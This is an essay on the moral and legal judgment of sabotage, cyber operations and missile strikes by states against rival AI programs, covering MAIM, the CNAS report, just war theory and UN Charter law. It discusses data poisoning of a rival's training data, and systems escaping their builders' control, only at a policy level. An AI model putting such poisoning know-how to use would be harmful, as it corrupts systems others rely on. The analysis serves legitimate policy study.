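# Judging sabotage, cyberattack and other force short of war against AI programs

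## The measures, the proposals and the idea of rules for force short of war

Limited force, or force short of war, is coercion by a state that damages, seizes or disables something, or kills on a small scale, without large-scale fighting. Examples include a navy stopping a ship and taking its cargo, an intelligence agency wrecking machinery with malicious code, and an air force bombing a single building. States used limited force long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence, and philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether it needs its own moral rules.

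Since 2025 several strategists, most of them American, have proposed or discussed limited force against a rival's advanced AI program. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. The first state to build such a system might gain a lasting lead over every other state, but it might also lose control of the system. A government that sees a rival getting close therefore has a motive to interfere, and the interference could start a war.

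Whether a government may act on that motive is a moral question, and the most developed thinking on it comes from work on the ethics of full-scale war.

### Just war theory

Just war theory is a tradition of moral thought that runs from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to present-day philosophers. Its adherents hold that some wars are justified, that most are not, and that there are tests for telling which. They reject pacifism, the view that no war is ever justified, and also the view that moral judgment has no place in relations between states.

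The moral rules on when going to war is justified go by the Latin name jus ad bellum. Writers differ a little over the list, but it usually has six tests, and a war has to pass all of them:

- Just cause: there is a wrong or threat serious enough to justify force in response. An armed attack on the state's own territory is the standard example.
- Right intention: the state fights for that cause and does not use it as cover for something else, such as taking land.
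- Legitimate authority: the decision comes from a body with the standing to commit the whole political community, which rules out a general or a company acting alone.
- Last resort: no less harmful measure would do.
- Probability of success: force has a reasonable chance of achieving the just cause.
- Proportionality: the harm is not excessive for the good achieved.

The hardest disputes about just cause concern force used before any attack. A state uses pre-emptive force against an imminent attack, as when an enemy army has massed at the border with orders to cross. It uses preventive force against a danger that may arise later, such as a neighbor whose army will be stronger than its own in ten years. Many just war theorists accept pre-emptive force in some circumstances but strongly distrust preventive force. Such later dangers are so common that a state allowed to fight over them would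 seldom lack an excuse.

A separate set of rules, jus in bello, covers conduct once a war has begun. Fighters may aim at military targets but never at civilians as such. If an attack on a military target will also kill civilians, the expected deaths must not be excessive compared with the military gain. This proportionality rule applies to a single attack, whereas proportionality in jus ad bellum applies to the war as a whole. Fighters must also do no more harm than the military purpose requires.

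On the traditional view, the rules for when to go to war are independent of the rules for how to fight, so a state can fight a justified war by atrocious means, and soldiers can follow the rules while fighting for a bad cause. Some recent theorists dispute this. They ask whether each person is liable, meaning that the person has lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed for a given purpose. In their view, wearing a uniform isn't enough to decide this. Liability matters for AI programs because the people in and around a data center are mostly engineers, guards and electricians, and it is far from obvious which of them, if any, are liable, or to what kinds of harm.

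### The gap that Walzer saw

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), probably the most widely read modern statement of just war theory. In 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq, he wrote a new preface for the fourth edition. Before the invasion, the United States and its allies had contained Iraq with an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that their aircraft enforced, sometimes by bombing. Walzer observed that an embargo or an air strike counts as an act of war in international law. But he thought it common sense that these measures are very different from war, because they do not bring the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of a full-scale attack.

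Jus ad bellum, the theory of when a state may go to war, handles such measures badly. Suppose a pilot bombs one radar station. If that is war, it has to meet the full standard for war, including last resort. But the bombing may be meant to avoid an invasion, and a state that must exhaust everything milder than war before using any force cannot use limited force as an alternative to war. If the bombing is not war, the theory does not apply to it, and the state could bomb as it liked.

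Walzer therefore called for a theory of just and unjust uses of force alongside the theory of just and unjust wars, and named it jus ad vim, from the Latin word for force. He expected it to permit more than jus ad bellum does, because limited force does less harm than war, but he warned against making it too permissive. In the preface he only sketched the idea and left the list of tests to others. Writers who took it up have added a separate test, the probability of escalation, which is the chance that limited force leads to war. Critics deny that limited force needs its own rules.

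Proposals to stop an AI program involve the kind of force short of war that Walzer described. Hardly anyone argues for invading a country to shut down its data centers. The suggested acts are smaller, and their supporters often present them as a way of keeping the peace. Much of the moral judgment depends on how demanding the standard should be for acts of that size.

### What a rival could act against

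An AI program consists of the chips, data centers, power, data, models and people that a state or company uses to build advanced AI. Chips do the computation. Data centers house tens of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a town or, for the largest, a city. A model learns from data during a long computation called a training run. The model itself is a very large file of numbers.

Chip factories and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon are further back in the supply chain. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) counts both among the inputs to AI progress, together with electricity and the capacity of capital markets to finance the work. The paper also lists elite engineers and data scientists, who number only in the hundreds. Their inclusion is uncomfortable because scarce inputs are tempting targets, and killing an engineer is a very different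 act from delaying a shipment of chips.

The mildest measures only withhold things from a rival. Export controls forbid a state's companies to sell it certain goods, and wider sanctions cut off money, services or trade. The United States has done this to China for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to three ideas that caught on in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. American policy then focused on chips as the way to slow China down. A government that believes these ideas will also find harsher measures more reasonable, because it will think it has little time and a great deal to lose.

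Above sanctions the measures become physical or intrusive:

- Espionage, in which a state copies information about a rival's program, or the technology itself, and leaves the program running.
- Seizure, in which it takes possession of goods such as chips, usually while they are in transit.
- Sabotage, in which agents or insiders spoil equipment, data or a model from within.
- A cyber operation, in which intruders disrupt computers or the systems that support them from a distance.
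- A strike, in which missiles, bombs or drones destroy a site.

A state can carry out several of these measures as covert operations, meaning operations planned so that it can deny responsibility. Sabotage and cyber operations suit secrecy best, while a missile strike on a rival's territory is hard to deny for long. Strikes on data centers have already happened. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts.

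### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from the March 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the same problem, describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed diagnosis and prescription.

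The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that because sabotage is fairly easy, the project will probably fail, and a state that foresees this will not start. They held that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In the rest of their strategy, states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use AI to build up their own economies and armed forces.

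They describe how rivals would act as an escalation ladder, which begins with espionage to learn what a rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or the infrastructure around them, and then physical strikes on data centers, which the three thought would probably be unnecessary. At the top, in dire circumstances, a state might threaten things unrelated to AI. The idea is that each side knows the steps and stops at one of the lower ones.

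MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only in part. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens ruin in retaliation for an attack, and the policy has succeeded when nobody fires. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI program itself, and it might carry out the milder forms of sabotage repeatedly in peacetime. A moral judgment of MAIM therefore has to cover much actual sabotage as well as the threat of it.

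MAIM is partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the forecast into three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. The second is that, given this expectation, China will act to stop the American program. The third is that, given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim depends on the one before it, so the conclusion is no more certain than the weakest of them. In Delaney's version the program under threat is American, and an American reader who finds sabotage of a Chinese data center easy to accept might first try the argument with an American data center as the target.

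A June 2026 paper for the RAND Corporation gives the forecast some support. In it, Philip Root, a former director of the Strategic Technology Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modeled the contest between the United States and China as a game with several stages. According to the summary by CISS (2026), a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he found that cooperation would bring the greatest advantage but that MAIM still dominates the equilibrium, in which each side has an incentive to damage the other's hardware and software. A cooperative equilibrium becomes possible only when each side recognizes that misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology could ruin them both.

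But a game model shows how self-interested states would behave under the payoffs the modeler assigned. States might have every incentive to sabotage one another and still be wrong to do it.

MAIM's proponents also offer it as advice. In their TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the framework will work only if the United States makes clear its position on destabilizing rival projects. The essay describes states expecting "preemptive sabotage", while *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the same thing "preventive sabotage". Strategists often treat the two words as near-synonyms, but just war theorists consider preemptive force more defensible than preventive force. Sabotaging a system that is still some way from completion seems, at first sight, to be preventive.

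Some people who take the danger seriously do not want to hold rivals back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. If a state could protect itself well enough by such means, it would be hard to call an attack on a rival's data center a last resort.

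### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

Newspapers picked up the subject in late summer 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) on August 27. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration.

Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and applies what he calls "informed speculation" to American and Chinese choices in that world. According to the summary, a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The summary also describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix, in which AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the fixed goal that it is in Silicon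 Valley.

The summary then makes nine recommendations. One is a scenario exercise for officials on "when and how the United States might intervene" if China were on its way to AGI. The summary does not recommend for or against intervening. The other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

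The press accounts were much sharper. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote for the technology site Futurism that Stokes had in effect proposed to flatten the competition by bombing it. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, opened with the bombing. Both articles described the report as treating AGI as inevitable, which conflicts with the stipulation in the summary. They differed on one passage. Wilkins wrote that a "laggard state" *could* try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which presents sabotage as an option. TechRadar has Stokes recommending it, saying that the United States *should* do so.

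Stokes did discuss strikes, as the journalists reported. Both accounts quote him as writing that "cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and TechRadar quotes his description of attacks with missiles and bombs as the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He listed strikes before China develops AGI as one possibility, and said that agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He came close to asking that someone settle the standard of evidence in advance, and most proposals of this kind do not go that far.

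Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, soon published an opinion piece that called the report highly inflammatory and likened talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It said the global digital order will collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a "strategic threat". The piece emphasized CNAS's closeness to the US government. It also quoted Stokes on the need to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" and took this as an admission that influencing policy was the aim from the start. In the fuller remark, Stokes was comparing the exercise with how an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons.

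An opinion piece is not a government's position, even in a state-run paper. The closest official statement is a reply to a reporter's question in March 2026 about a different matter, American plans to use AI tools to scan China's power grids and other networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning, the spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. It would be rash to assume from Stokes's remark about retaliation that Beijing regards a cyber operation as minor.

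William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also said it would be the height of recklessness to strike them for how they "might or might not be used in the future". This second point is a long-standing objection to preventive force.

TechRadar raised a different difficulty. If China's possible misuse of AGI justifies bombing Chinese data centers, would China be justified in bombing American ones to preserve itself? The article also asked how anyone would verify that China has AGI. It made both points in passing, between jokes, but the first seriously constrains any moral rule about such strikes. A rule that permits the United States to strike must also permit anyone else in the same position to strike, unless someone can show a relevant difference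 between them.

### An invented case

People tend to judge real proposals by their opinions of the countries involved before they apply the tests. An invented case keeps those opinions separate from the tests.

State A and State B are rivals, and B has an advanced AI program. Within two years B may build a system that either does what B's government wants and lets B dominate A, or escapes B's control and endangers people in both states. A does not know whether B will succeed, or which result would follow if it did.

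A's government is considering three measures. It could seize a shipment of chips bound for B's program, halt a training run with a cyber operation, or fire missiles at the data center where B trains its models.

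## Deciding what kind of act is proposed and what the law says about it

State A's officials call their options a seizure, a cyber operation and a missile strike, but these names are too loose to judge the measures by. A seizure could mean taking chips in A's own port or boarding a foreign ship on the open sea. A cyber operation could stop B's computers for a weekend or black out the nearest city. The officials first need to write down what each measure would take, disable or destroy, where it would happen, whether anyone could undo it, and who might get hurt. With that description they can work out whether the act is a form of violence, which is a moral question, and then which legal rules apply.

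### Violence when nobody is hurt

Whether an act counts as violence matters because violence requires an especially good reason, and because people often accept violence as a response to wrongful violence. If halting B's training run is violence, A needs a stronger justification. If A has none, B has a better claim to respond with violence.

On the everyday definition, violence is severe, deliberate harm, usually to someone's body, by sudden and forceful means. Corrupting a data set doesn't fit that definition. But neither does slow poisoning, as the philosopher John Harris pointed out, and putting poison in someone's food certainly seems violent.

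The political theorist Christopher Finlay defines an act of violence as one that combines two intentions. The attacker intends destructive harm, and also chooses a technique meant to remove or get around the target's means of escape or defense. A spear has a sharp point so that it wounds, and it flies fast so that the target cannot step aside. The definition also covers a woman who poisons a friend's tea and chats with her until the cup is empty, because she has both intentions even though nothing loud or forceful happens.

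The word "destructive" excludes theft. A thief who drives off in your car gains what you lose, whereas an enemy who sets fire to it gains only revenge. Finlay calls the theft an appropriative harm and the burning a destructive one, and he counts only destructive harm as violence.

Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian centrifuges while hiding from the plant's safety systems, was violence in Finlay's sense. Secretly corrupting or deleting valuable data is also violence, even if every machine still works afterwards. Copying secrets is not violence, and flooding a server with requests usually isn't either, because it only obstructs. Sanctions and embargoes mostly withhold a benefit rather than destroy something the target already has. An operation that blinds a radar so that bombers can get through is part of the bombing, even if it does little damage by itself.

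Finlay thinks some acts of violence are worse than others. In his view, destroying data that matter greatly to many people is worse than blowing up property that matters little to a few. He also thinks that calling an act violence does not settle whether it is justified, because the attacker still has to show that the harm is proportionate, necessary and aimed at people who are liable to it.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war studies, disagrees about what violence is. He argued in *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013) that the human body is the foundation of violence, and that code can hurt someone only through a machine, using energy already in the machine. Rid also held that sabotage need not be violent, citing the union organizer Arturo Giovannitti, who in 1913 defended it as temporarily disabling machines so that strikebreakers could not use them. Stopping physical machinery often meant breaking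 it. Software makes it easier to avoid such damage, and Rid concluded that cyberattacks reduce the violence involved in sabotage and espionage.

Rid's remark about bodies proves less than it seems. Someone who cuts a car's brake lines also relies on the car's own energy to do the harm, and few people would hesitate to call that violent. Rid accepted that code can cause violence indirectly. His argument about temporary disabling is stronger, and Finlay largely agrees with it. They disagree about lasting damage to data, which a saboteur of an AI program might well want to cause.

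Egloff and Shires (2021) give a third definition in *The better angels of our digital nature*, where violence is intentional and proximate harm to things that people value, namely the body, emotional life and community. Damage to property counts only if it affects one of these, which they expect it often will. They complain that scholars of strategy have looked only for physical injury and so classed cyber operations as non-violent, and that states have therefore done serious harm without recognizing it. But their definition has no lower limit, so even very slight harm counts as violence, and judging an act still requires knowing how severe it is.

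For State A, the disagreement matters most in classifying the cyber operation. If the operation pauses the training run and B can later resume from saved work, neither Finlay nor Rid has much reason to call it violence. If it secretly ruins the model, it is violence by Finlay's definition but probably not by Rid's.

Finlay's test is also hard to apply to the seizure. If A puts the chips into its own data centers, it has committed something like theft. If A locks them in a warehouse, B loses chips but A gains safety, so the gain no longer matches the loss and the act starts to look destructive. But A could still return the chips, whereas it could not undo a bombing, so a reversible seizure is much nearer to theft than to a strike.

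Finlay's definition is safer for A to use, because a purely physical definition would let planners avoid the burden of justification by targeting data, even if B lost just as much.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, made the closest legal study of such a proposal in *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023). They considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop its AI. The methods included data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong things, and other ways of spoiling data or denying access to it. Corn and Jensen summarized the argument in *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a post for the Lieber Institute, a center on the law of war at West Point. They took the legal rules in order of seriousness, beginning with force, and A's lawyers could do the same.

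Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The Lieber Institute post lists three exceptions: the affected state consents, the UN Security Council authorizes the force, or a state is defending itself under Article 51. In a contest between the United States and China, either country could block Council authorization, because both are permanent members with a veto. The ban on threats also matters for deterrence, because a government may breach it just by promising missile strikes on any rival data center that gets too far ahead.

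In the UN Charter's ban on force, "force" means armed force. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an entry in an online legal toolkit from NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, the Charter's drafters expressly rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond that. A missile strike on a data center is therefore force even if the building is empty, while export controls and sanctions are not, however much harm they do.

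Cyber operations are harder to classify. The Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* reports little sincere objection to treating a cyber operation as force if it causes physical damage or injury that would count as force had a bomb caused it. The dispute is about other effects. As of 2021, the CCDCOE entry found little state practice to support calling a non-destructive operation force, even when it hit critical infrastructure, and no targeted state had called it that.

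Governments have since published more of their views. *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, an account in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery of a paper by two lawyers from the Tallinn center, reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members had a published position by early 2026. Seventeen had issued their own, including Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and ten were covered only by a European Union declaration of November 2024. The allies judge a cyber operation by its effects. Their usual examples of force are damaged critical infrastructure and downed aircraft, but many would also consider severe non-physical effects, including economic harm. Halting a training run could be very expensive, so some governments might call it force even if no machine was broken.

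### Self-defense

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use necessary and proportionate force to defend itself against an armed attack. Corn and Jensen read this to include imminent attacks. They found that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, or to any use of force, against the United States. The United States would therefore have no right of self-defense against it, and a US operation against it that amounted to force would be unlawful.

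In their view, data poisoning avoids this problem because it would probably not be force. It distorts what a model learns and need not break or injure anything. They thought the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold for force, even ones that disrupt a system or deny access to it. A state that stays below the threshold does not need to claim self-defense, so the long-running arguments about how imminent an attack must be, which matter a great deal for a missile strike, no longer apply.

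Building a capability is not an attack, and this legal difficulty remains even if B's system could disarm A within hours of completion. Someone who fears superintelligence may object that A would then have no time to wait for an imminent attack. Corn and Jensen were writing about technological rivalry in general and did not base their case on such a system. Whether fear of one could morally justify preventive force is a separate question.

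Paul Stephan, who advised the Pentagon's general counsel, warned in an interview with the University of Virginia School of Law that lowering the threshold so that attacks on data count as armed attacks would make lethal retaliation easier to justify. For example, if a country without nuclear weapons brought down a financial market by computer, the United States might be able to justify replying with cruise missiles. Stephan wants the rules on going to war to block such a response.

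Finlay is more willing to allow a physical response, provided the harm is comparable and falls on the people responsible. But Stephan's warning should worry A whether or not it accepts Finlay's ethics. If A's lawyers argue that B commits an armed attack by corrupting data, B can cite the same argument to justify answering A's own cyber operation with missiles.

Governments do not agree about the threshold either. Most NATO allies reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so a state may have no right to respond with force to a lesser but still unlawful use of force. The United States does not distinguish between a use of force and an armed attack, as Richard Visek, the State Department's acting legal adviser, acknowledged in a 2024 lecture that ComplexDiscovery mentions. Under the American reading, both China and the United States would have a right of self-defense at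 a lower level of force.

### Intervention in another state's affairs

An act that falls short of force can still be a prohibited intervention. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the rule against intervention by arming and training the contra rebels. To break the rule, an act must be coercive and must concern matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its economic system and foreign policy (its "reserved domain", or *domaine réservé*). In the same judgment, the Court declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the rule, which is one reason sanctions are usually lawful.

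Both elements are vague. The Lieber Institute post applies them to data poisoning. Under its analysis, whether the act is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends, not on the kind of data or the mere fact of corrupting them. The poisoning may be coercive if the United States means to dictate what China does or to take away a prerogative that the law protects. Whether the data are public or private may still matter to the reserved domain. Corn and Jensen also thought that the answer would depend on where the data came from and how valuable they were to AI development at the time, and they stressed that there is hardly any state practice to go by.

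They concluded that carefully designed operations might avoid the rule. That is plausible for a small operation that spoils one commercial data set and delays a company by a few weeks. It is much less plausible for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, which is meant to make a rival's bid for AI dominance fail. A state seems entitled to decide for itself whether to pursue advanced AI, and a saboteur who makes its program fail takes that decision away.

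A defender of sabotage could reply that coercion means pressing a government into a choice it would not freely make, and that officials who do not know about the sabotage are under no pressure. This reading has the strange result that the better A hides a covert operation, the less likely it is to be intervention. It also fits badly with Corn and Jensen's own test, under which depriving a state of a protected prerogative can be coercion whether or not the state notices.

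### Sovereignty

Lawyers disagree about whether an operation can be unlawful solely because it breaches another state's sovereignty, even if it involves no force or coercion. The toolkit at the CCDCOE quotes a 1928 arbitral award, *Island of Palmas*, which defines sovereignty as independence, meaning the right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory to the exclusion of every other state. Everyone accepts that sovereignty matters in this sense, but the British government, with some American support, treats it in cyberspace as a guiding principle that cannot itself be breached. Most NATO allies treat it as a rule that an operation can breach.

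Most of the allies who treat it as a rule would probably say that an operation causing physical damage or injury breaks it, and that one with negligible effects does not. They would judge everything in between case by case, by its scale and severity. The Czech Republic, whose position the CCDCOE toolkit reproduces, counts disruption of infrastructure that has a significant impact on national security or the economy. By that standard, halting the training run of a major national program would very likely be a violation. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* records a stricter view, that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems abroad may be enough.

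Outside NATO, support for sovereignty in cyberspace is at least as strong. South Korea took the position in 2025 that sovereignty applies in cyberspace just as it does elsewhere, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. China declared in its 2017 cyberspace strategy that no country should engage in cyber activities that undermine another's national security. Chatham House, a London research institute, found it unclear whether China would consider an operation too mild to count as intervention to be a violation of sovereignty. But China would be unlikely to take the British view after someone had sabotaged a Chinese AI program.

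This dispute affects Corn and Jensen's claim that international law would not bar a well-designed operation that stayed below the level of force and did not breach the rule on intervention. The claim holds only if sovereignty is not a rule, or if the operation's effects are too slight to breach it. An operation with effects slight enough to be lawful on the Czech government's view might not delay China's program enough to be worth carrying out.

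### Countermeasures

A state wronged by another may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. Under Australia's definition, which the CCDCOE toolkit quotes, countermeasures aim to make the other state stop its unlawful conduct or repair the damage. Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips, are not countermeasures and need no legal excuse.

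The conditions, which GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) sets out, are strict:

- The other state must already have committed an internationally wrongful act.
- The measure must be directed at that state, and its aim must be to bring the state back into compliance.
- It must be necessary and proportionate.
- It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The injured state should normally try to settle the dispute and give notice first, although urgent cases allow some exceptions.

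Countermeasures also may not involve force.

A's main obstacle is the requirement of a prior wrong. Building advanced AI breaks no general rule of international law. In the Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen found that in most cases Chinese AI research would not be a prohibited intervention in American affairs, and so would not justify countermeasures. Even a proven theft of A's models by B might not be enough, because Corn and Jensen know of no general rule that makes espionage unlawful as such.

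Even if B had committed a clear wrong, covert sabotage would be an odd countermeasure, because B can hardly return to compliance if it doesn't know that anyone is complaining. Permanently ruining a model also fails the reversibility requirement, which a pause in training might meet.

If A acts on an unfounded belief that B broke the law, A may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, according to the CCDCOE toolkit. This is a particular danger online, where it is often hard to prove who did what. But South Korea argues, according to CADE, that the anonymity of cyberspace puts victims at a disadvantage and makes countermeasures more necessary. A also can't easily turn to other states for help, since Delerue's survey of national positions found only six states that clearly support some countermeasures by a state that was not itself injured.

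### The plea of necessity

Necessity looks like the most promising argument for someone worried about superintelligence, because it does not require B to have done anything wrong. A state that pleads necessity admits that it broke an obligation and claims that it had to. The UN's International Law Commission stated the accepted conditions in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity. On the usual view, necessity cannot excuse a use of force.

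In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The court found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain to qualify.

State A would probably lose for the same reason, since the danger from B's program is also uncertain. A would have an easier case if it could prove that B's system was about to escape and endanger both populations, because stopping it would then protect B's essential interests too. But if A is racing to build the same kind of system, B could reply that A helped create the danger.

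### The measures side by side

A can choose where to seize the chips. In its own port, A acts under its own customs law, although a trade treaty may limit what it can do. On the open sea, generally only the state whose flag a merchant ship flies has authority over it, so A would normally need that state's consent to board. In the territory of B or a third state, A would need the local government's consent.

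The table assumes that B has not attacked A or broken any obligation toward it.

| Measure | Violence, on Finlay's definition | Force under Article 2(4) | Prohibited intervention | Breach of sovereignty | Self-defense, countermeasures or necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Usually not | No | Usually not; disputed if they aim to dictate policy | No | Not needed, unless they break a treaty |
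| Export controls | No | No | Very unlikely | No | Not needed, unless they break a treaty |
| Seizure at home (A takes the chips in its own port) | No, if A can return the chips | No | Unlikely | No | Not needed, unless it breaks a treaty |
| Seizure abroad (A takes the chips at sea or on foreign soil) | Yes, if A attacks the crew or destroys the chips | Likely, if A uses armed force | Possible | Yes on foreign soil; at sea it infringes the flag state's rights | Probably none available |
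| Cyber operation (A halts B's training run) | Yes, if it secretly ruins the model; probably not, if it only pauses the run | Probably not, without physical damage | Likely, if the aim is to stop B's program | Disputed; likely if the effects are serious | No prior wrong for a countermeasure; necessity very doubtful |
| Strike (A fires missiles at the data center) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, without an actual or imminent armed attack |

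The entries for the cyber operation are the least certain, and A can change them by changing the plan. A short pause that breaks nothing is easier to defend under every test than destroying the model. Officials should therefore classify the operation they would actually carry out. Legal approval for a pause does not cover a more destructive version adopted later.

### Why lawful does not mean justified

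Corn and Jensen claimed only that the law did not rule out sabotage, and said they were not advocating it. Much of the legal latitude they found exists because governments have not agreed on a rule, and that lack of agreement gives A no moral reason to go ahead.

An act's legal category is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Broad sanctions that keep medicine out of a country can kill far more people than a missile that hits an empty building, yet only the missile counts as force. A state can impose export controls for a bad reason, such as helping its own companies, without breaking any general rule. When an act is lawful in itself, A does not have to show a court that the act is likely to work or that nothing milder would be enough.

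Illegality still matters morally. States rely on the rules on force and sovereignty when they plan, and a state that breaks those rules makes it easier for others to break them. State A would need to explain why its fear of State B's program outweighs that damage.

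## Choosing between the rules of war and separate rules for limited force

Before State A can defend its plan, it has to know which standard the plan must meet. Some philosophers would hold all three measures to jus ad bellum, the rules for going to war. Others would use jus ad vim, the separate rules that Walzer called for. The problem is common. Christian Nikolaus Braun, who teaches defence studies at King's College London, wrote in *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022) that limited force has been the main form of armed conflict since 1945, despite the war in Ukraine.

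### The argument for separate rules

Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun made the first systematic attempt at such rules in 2013, in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. (Megan Braun and Christian Braun are different people, and they disagree.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Limited force differs morally from war. It usually destroys less, its effects are easier to predict, and it puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk.
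2. Theorists designed the tests of jus ad bellum for war, and these tests give poor guidance on anything smaller.
3. The tests therefore need adjusting, or "recalibrating", for limited force.
4. The main advantage of limited force is that it avoids war, so it must also pass a new test, the probability of escalation.

Much of their evidence came from American drone strikes. They compared the 34,500 civilian casualties in Iraq in 2006 with the deaths from strikes in Pakistan, at most 2,283 between 2004 and 2011. This large difference in the amount of harm supports only the first step, because one law can cover acts that do different amounts of harm. The law of theft, for example, covers stealing a bicycle as well as stealing a truck.

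Limited force isn't always small, either. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out that the containment of Iraq, Walzer's own example, involved about 34,000 flights a year and killed some 300 civilians, along with many soldiers whose deaths nobody properly recorded.

### How the tests would change

Brunstetter and Megan Braun adjusted the tests one by one:

- Just cause: only defense of oneself or others counts, as in war, but they read "defense" more broadly. An attack on an embassy, for example, might justify limited force without justifying a war.
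- Last resort: the state must first try diplomacy and police work, although this requirement is less exacting than it is for war. Limited force is an alternative to war, so its failure does not entitle the state to invade.
- Proportionality: the state works out the most force that the situation could justify and treats that as a ceiling. It does not start low and plan to climb.
- Probability of success: success means achieving the aim without causing a war.
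- Probability of escalation: if limited force is likely to lead to war, the state has to meet the stricter standard for war.
- Right intention: the state aims only to end a particular threat, with as little damage as possible. A few air strikes cannot remake another country.
- Legitimate authority: the state normally needs approval from the UN Security Council.

Walzer allows a state to attack civilians in a supreme emergency, and his main example is the threat from Nazi Germany during part of the Second World War. Brunstetter and Megan Braun do not allow this exception when a state uses limited force. They also accept fewer unintended civilian deaths than they would in war, because the wrong that provoked the force was smaller.

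Their rules are therefore looser than jus ad bellum in some respects and stricter in others. A government that wants the looser test of just cause must also accept the strict protection of civilians, even if its officials consider a rival's superintelligence a supreme emergency.

They suggested one large exception, though. If a state were about to acquire nuclear weapons and limited force had a good chance of preventing it, they thought other states should perhaps try limited force even if failure would lead to war. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon will want the same exception for force against AI programs.

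### Security Council approval

Brunstetter and Megan Braun considered three ways to authorize limited force. A state might decide alone, claiming self-defense. It might need support from many other states, whose willingness to join would be some evidence that the amount of force was right. Or it might need the Security Council's approval every time.

They settled on a weaker form of the third answer, in which Council approval is the basic condition in most cases but a state may argue for an exception in a hard case or where the collective process is flawed. They knew that a veto could block a justified use of force, but cited the political scientist Alex Bellamy, who thought the Council had done its job remarkably well since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

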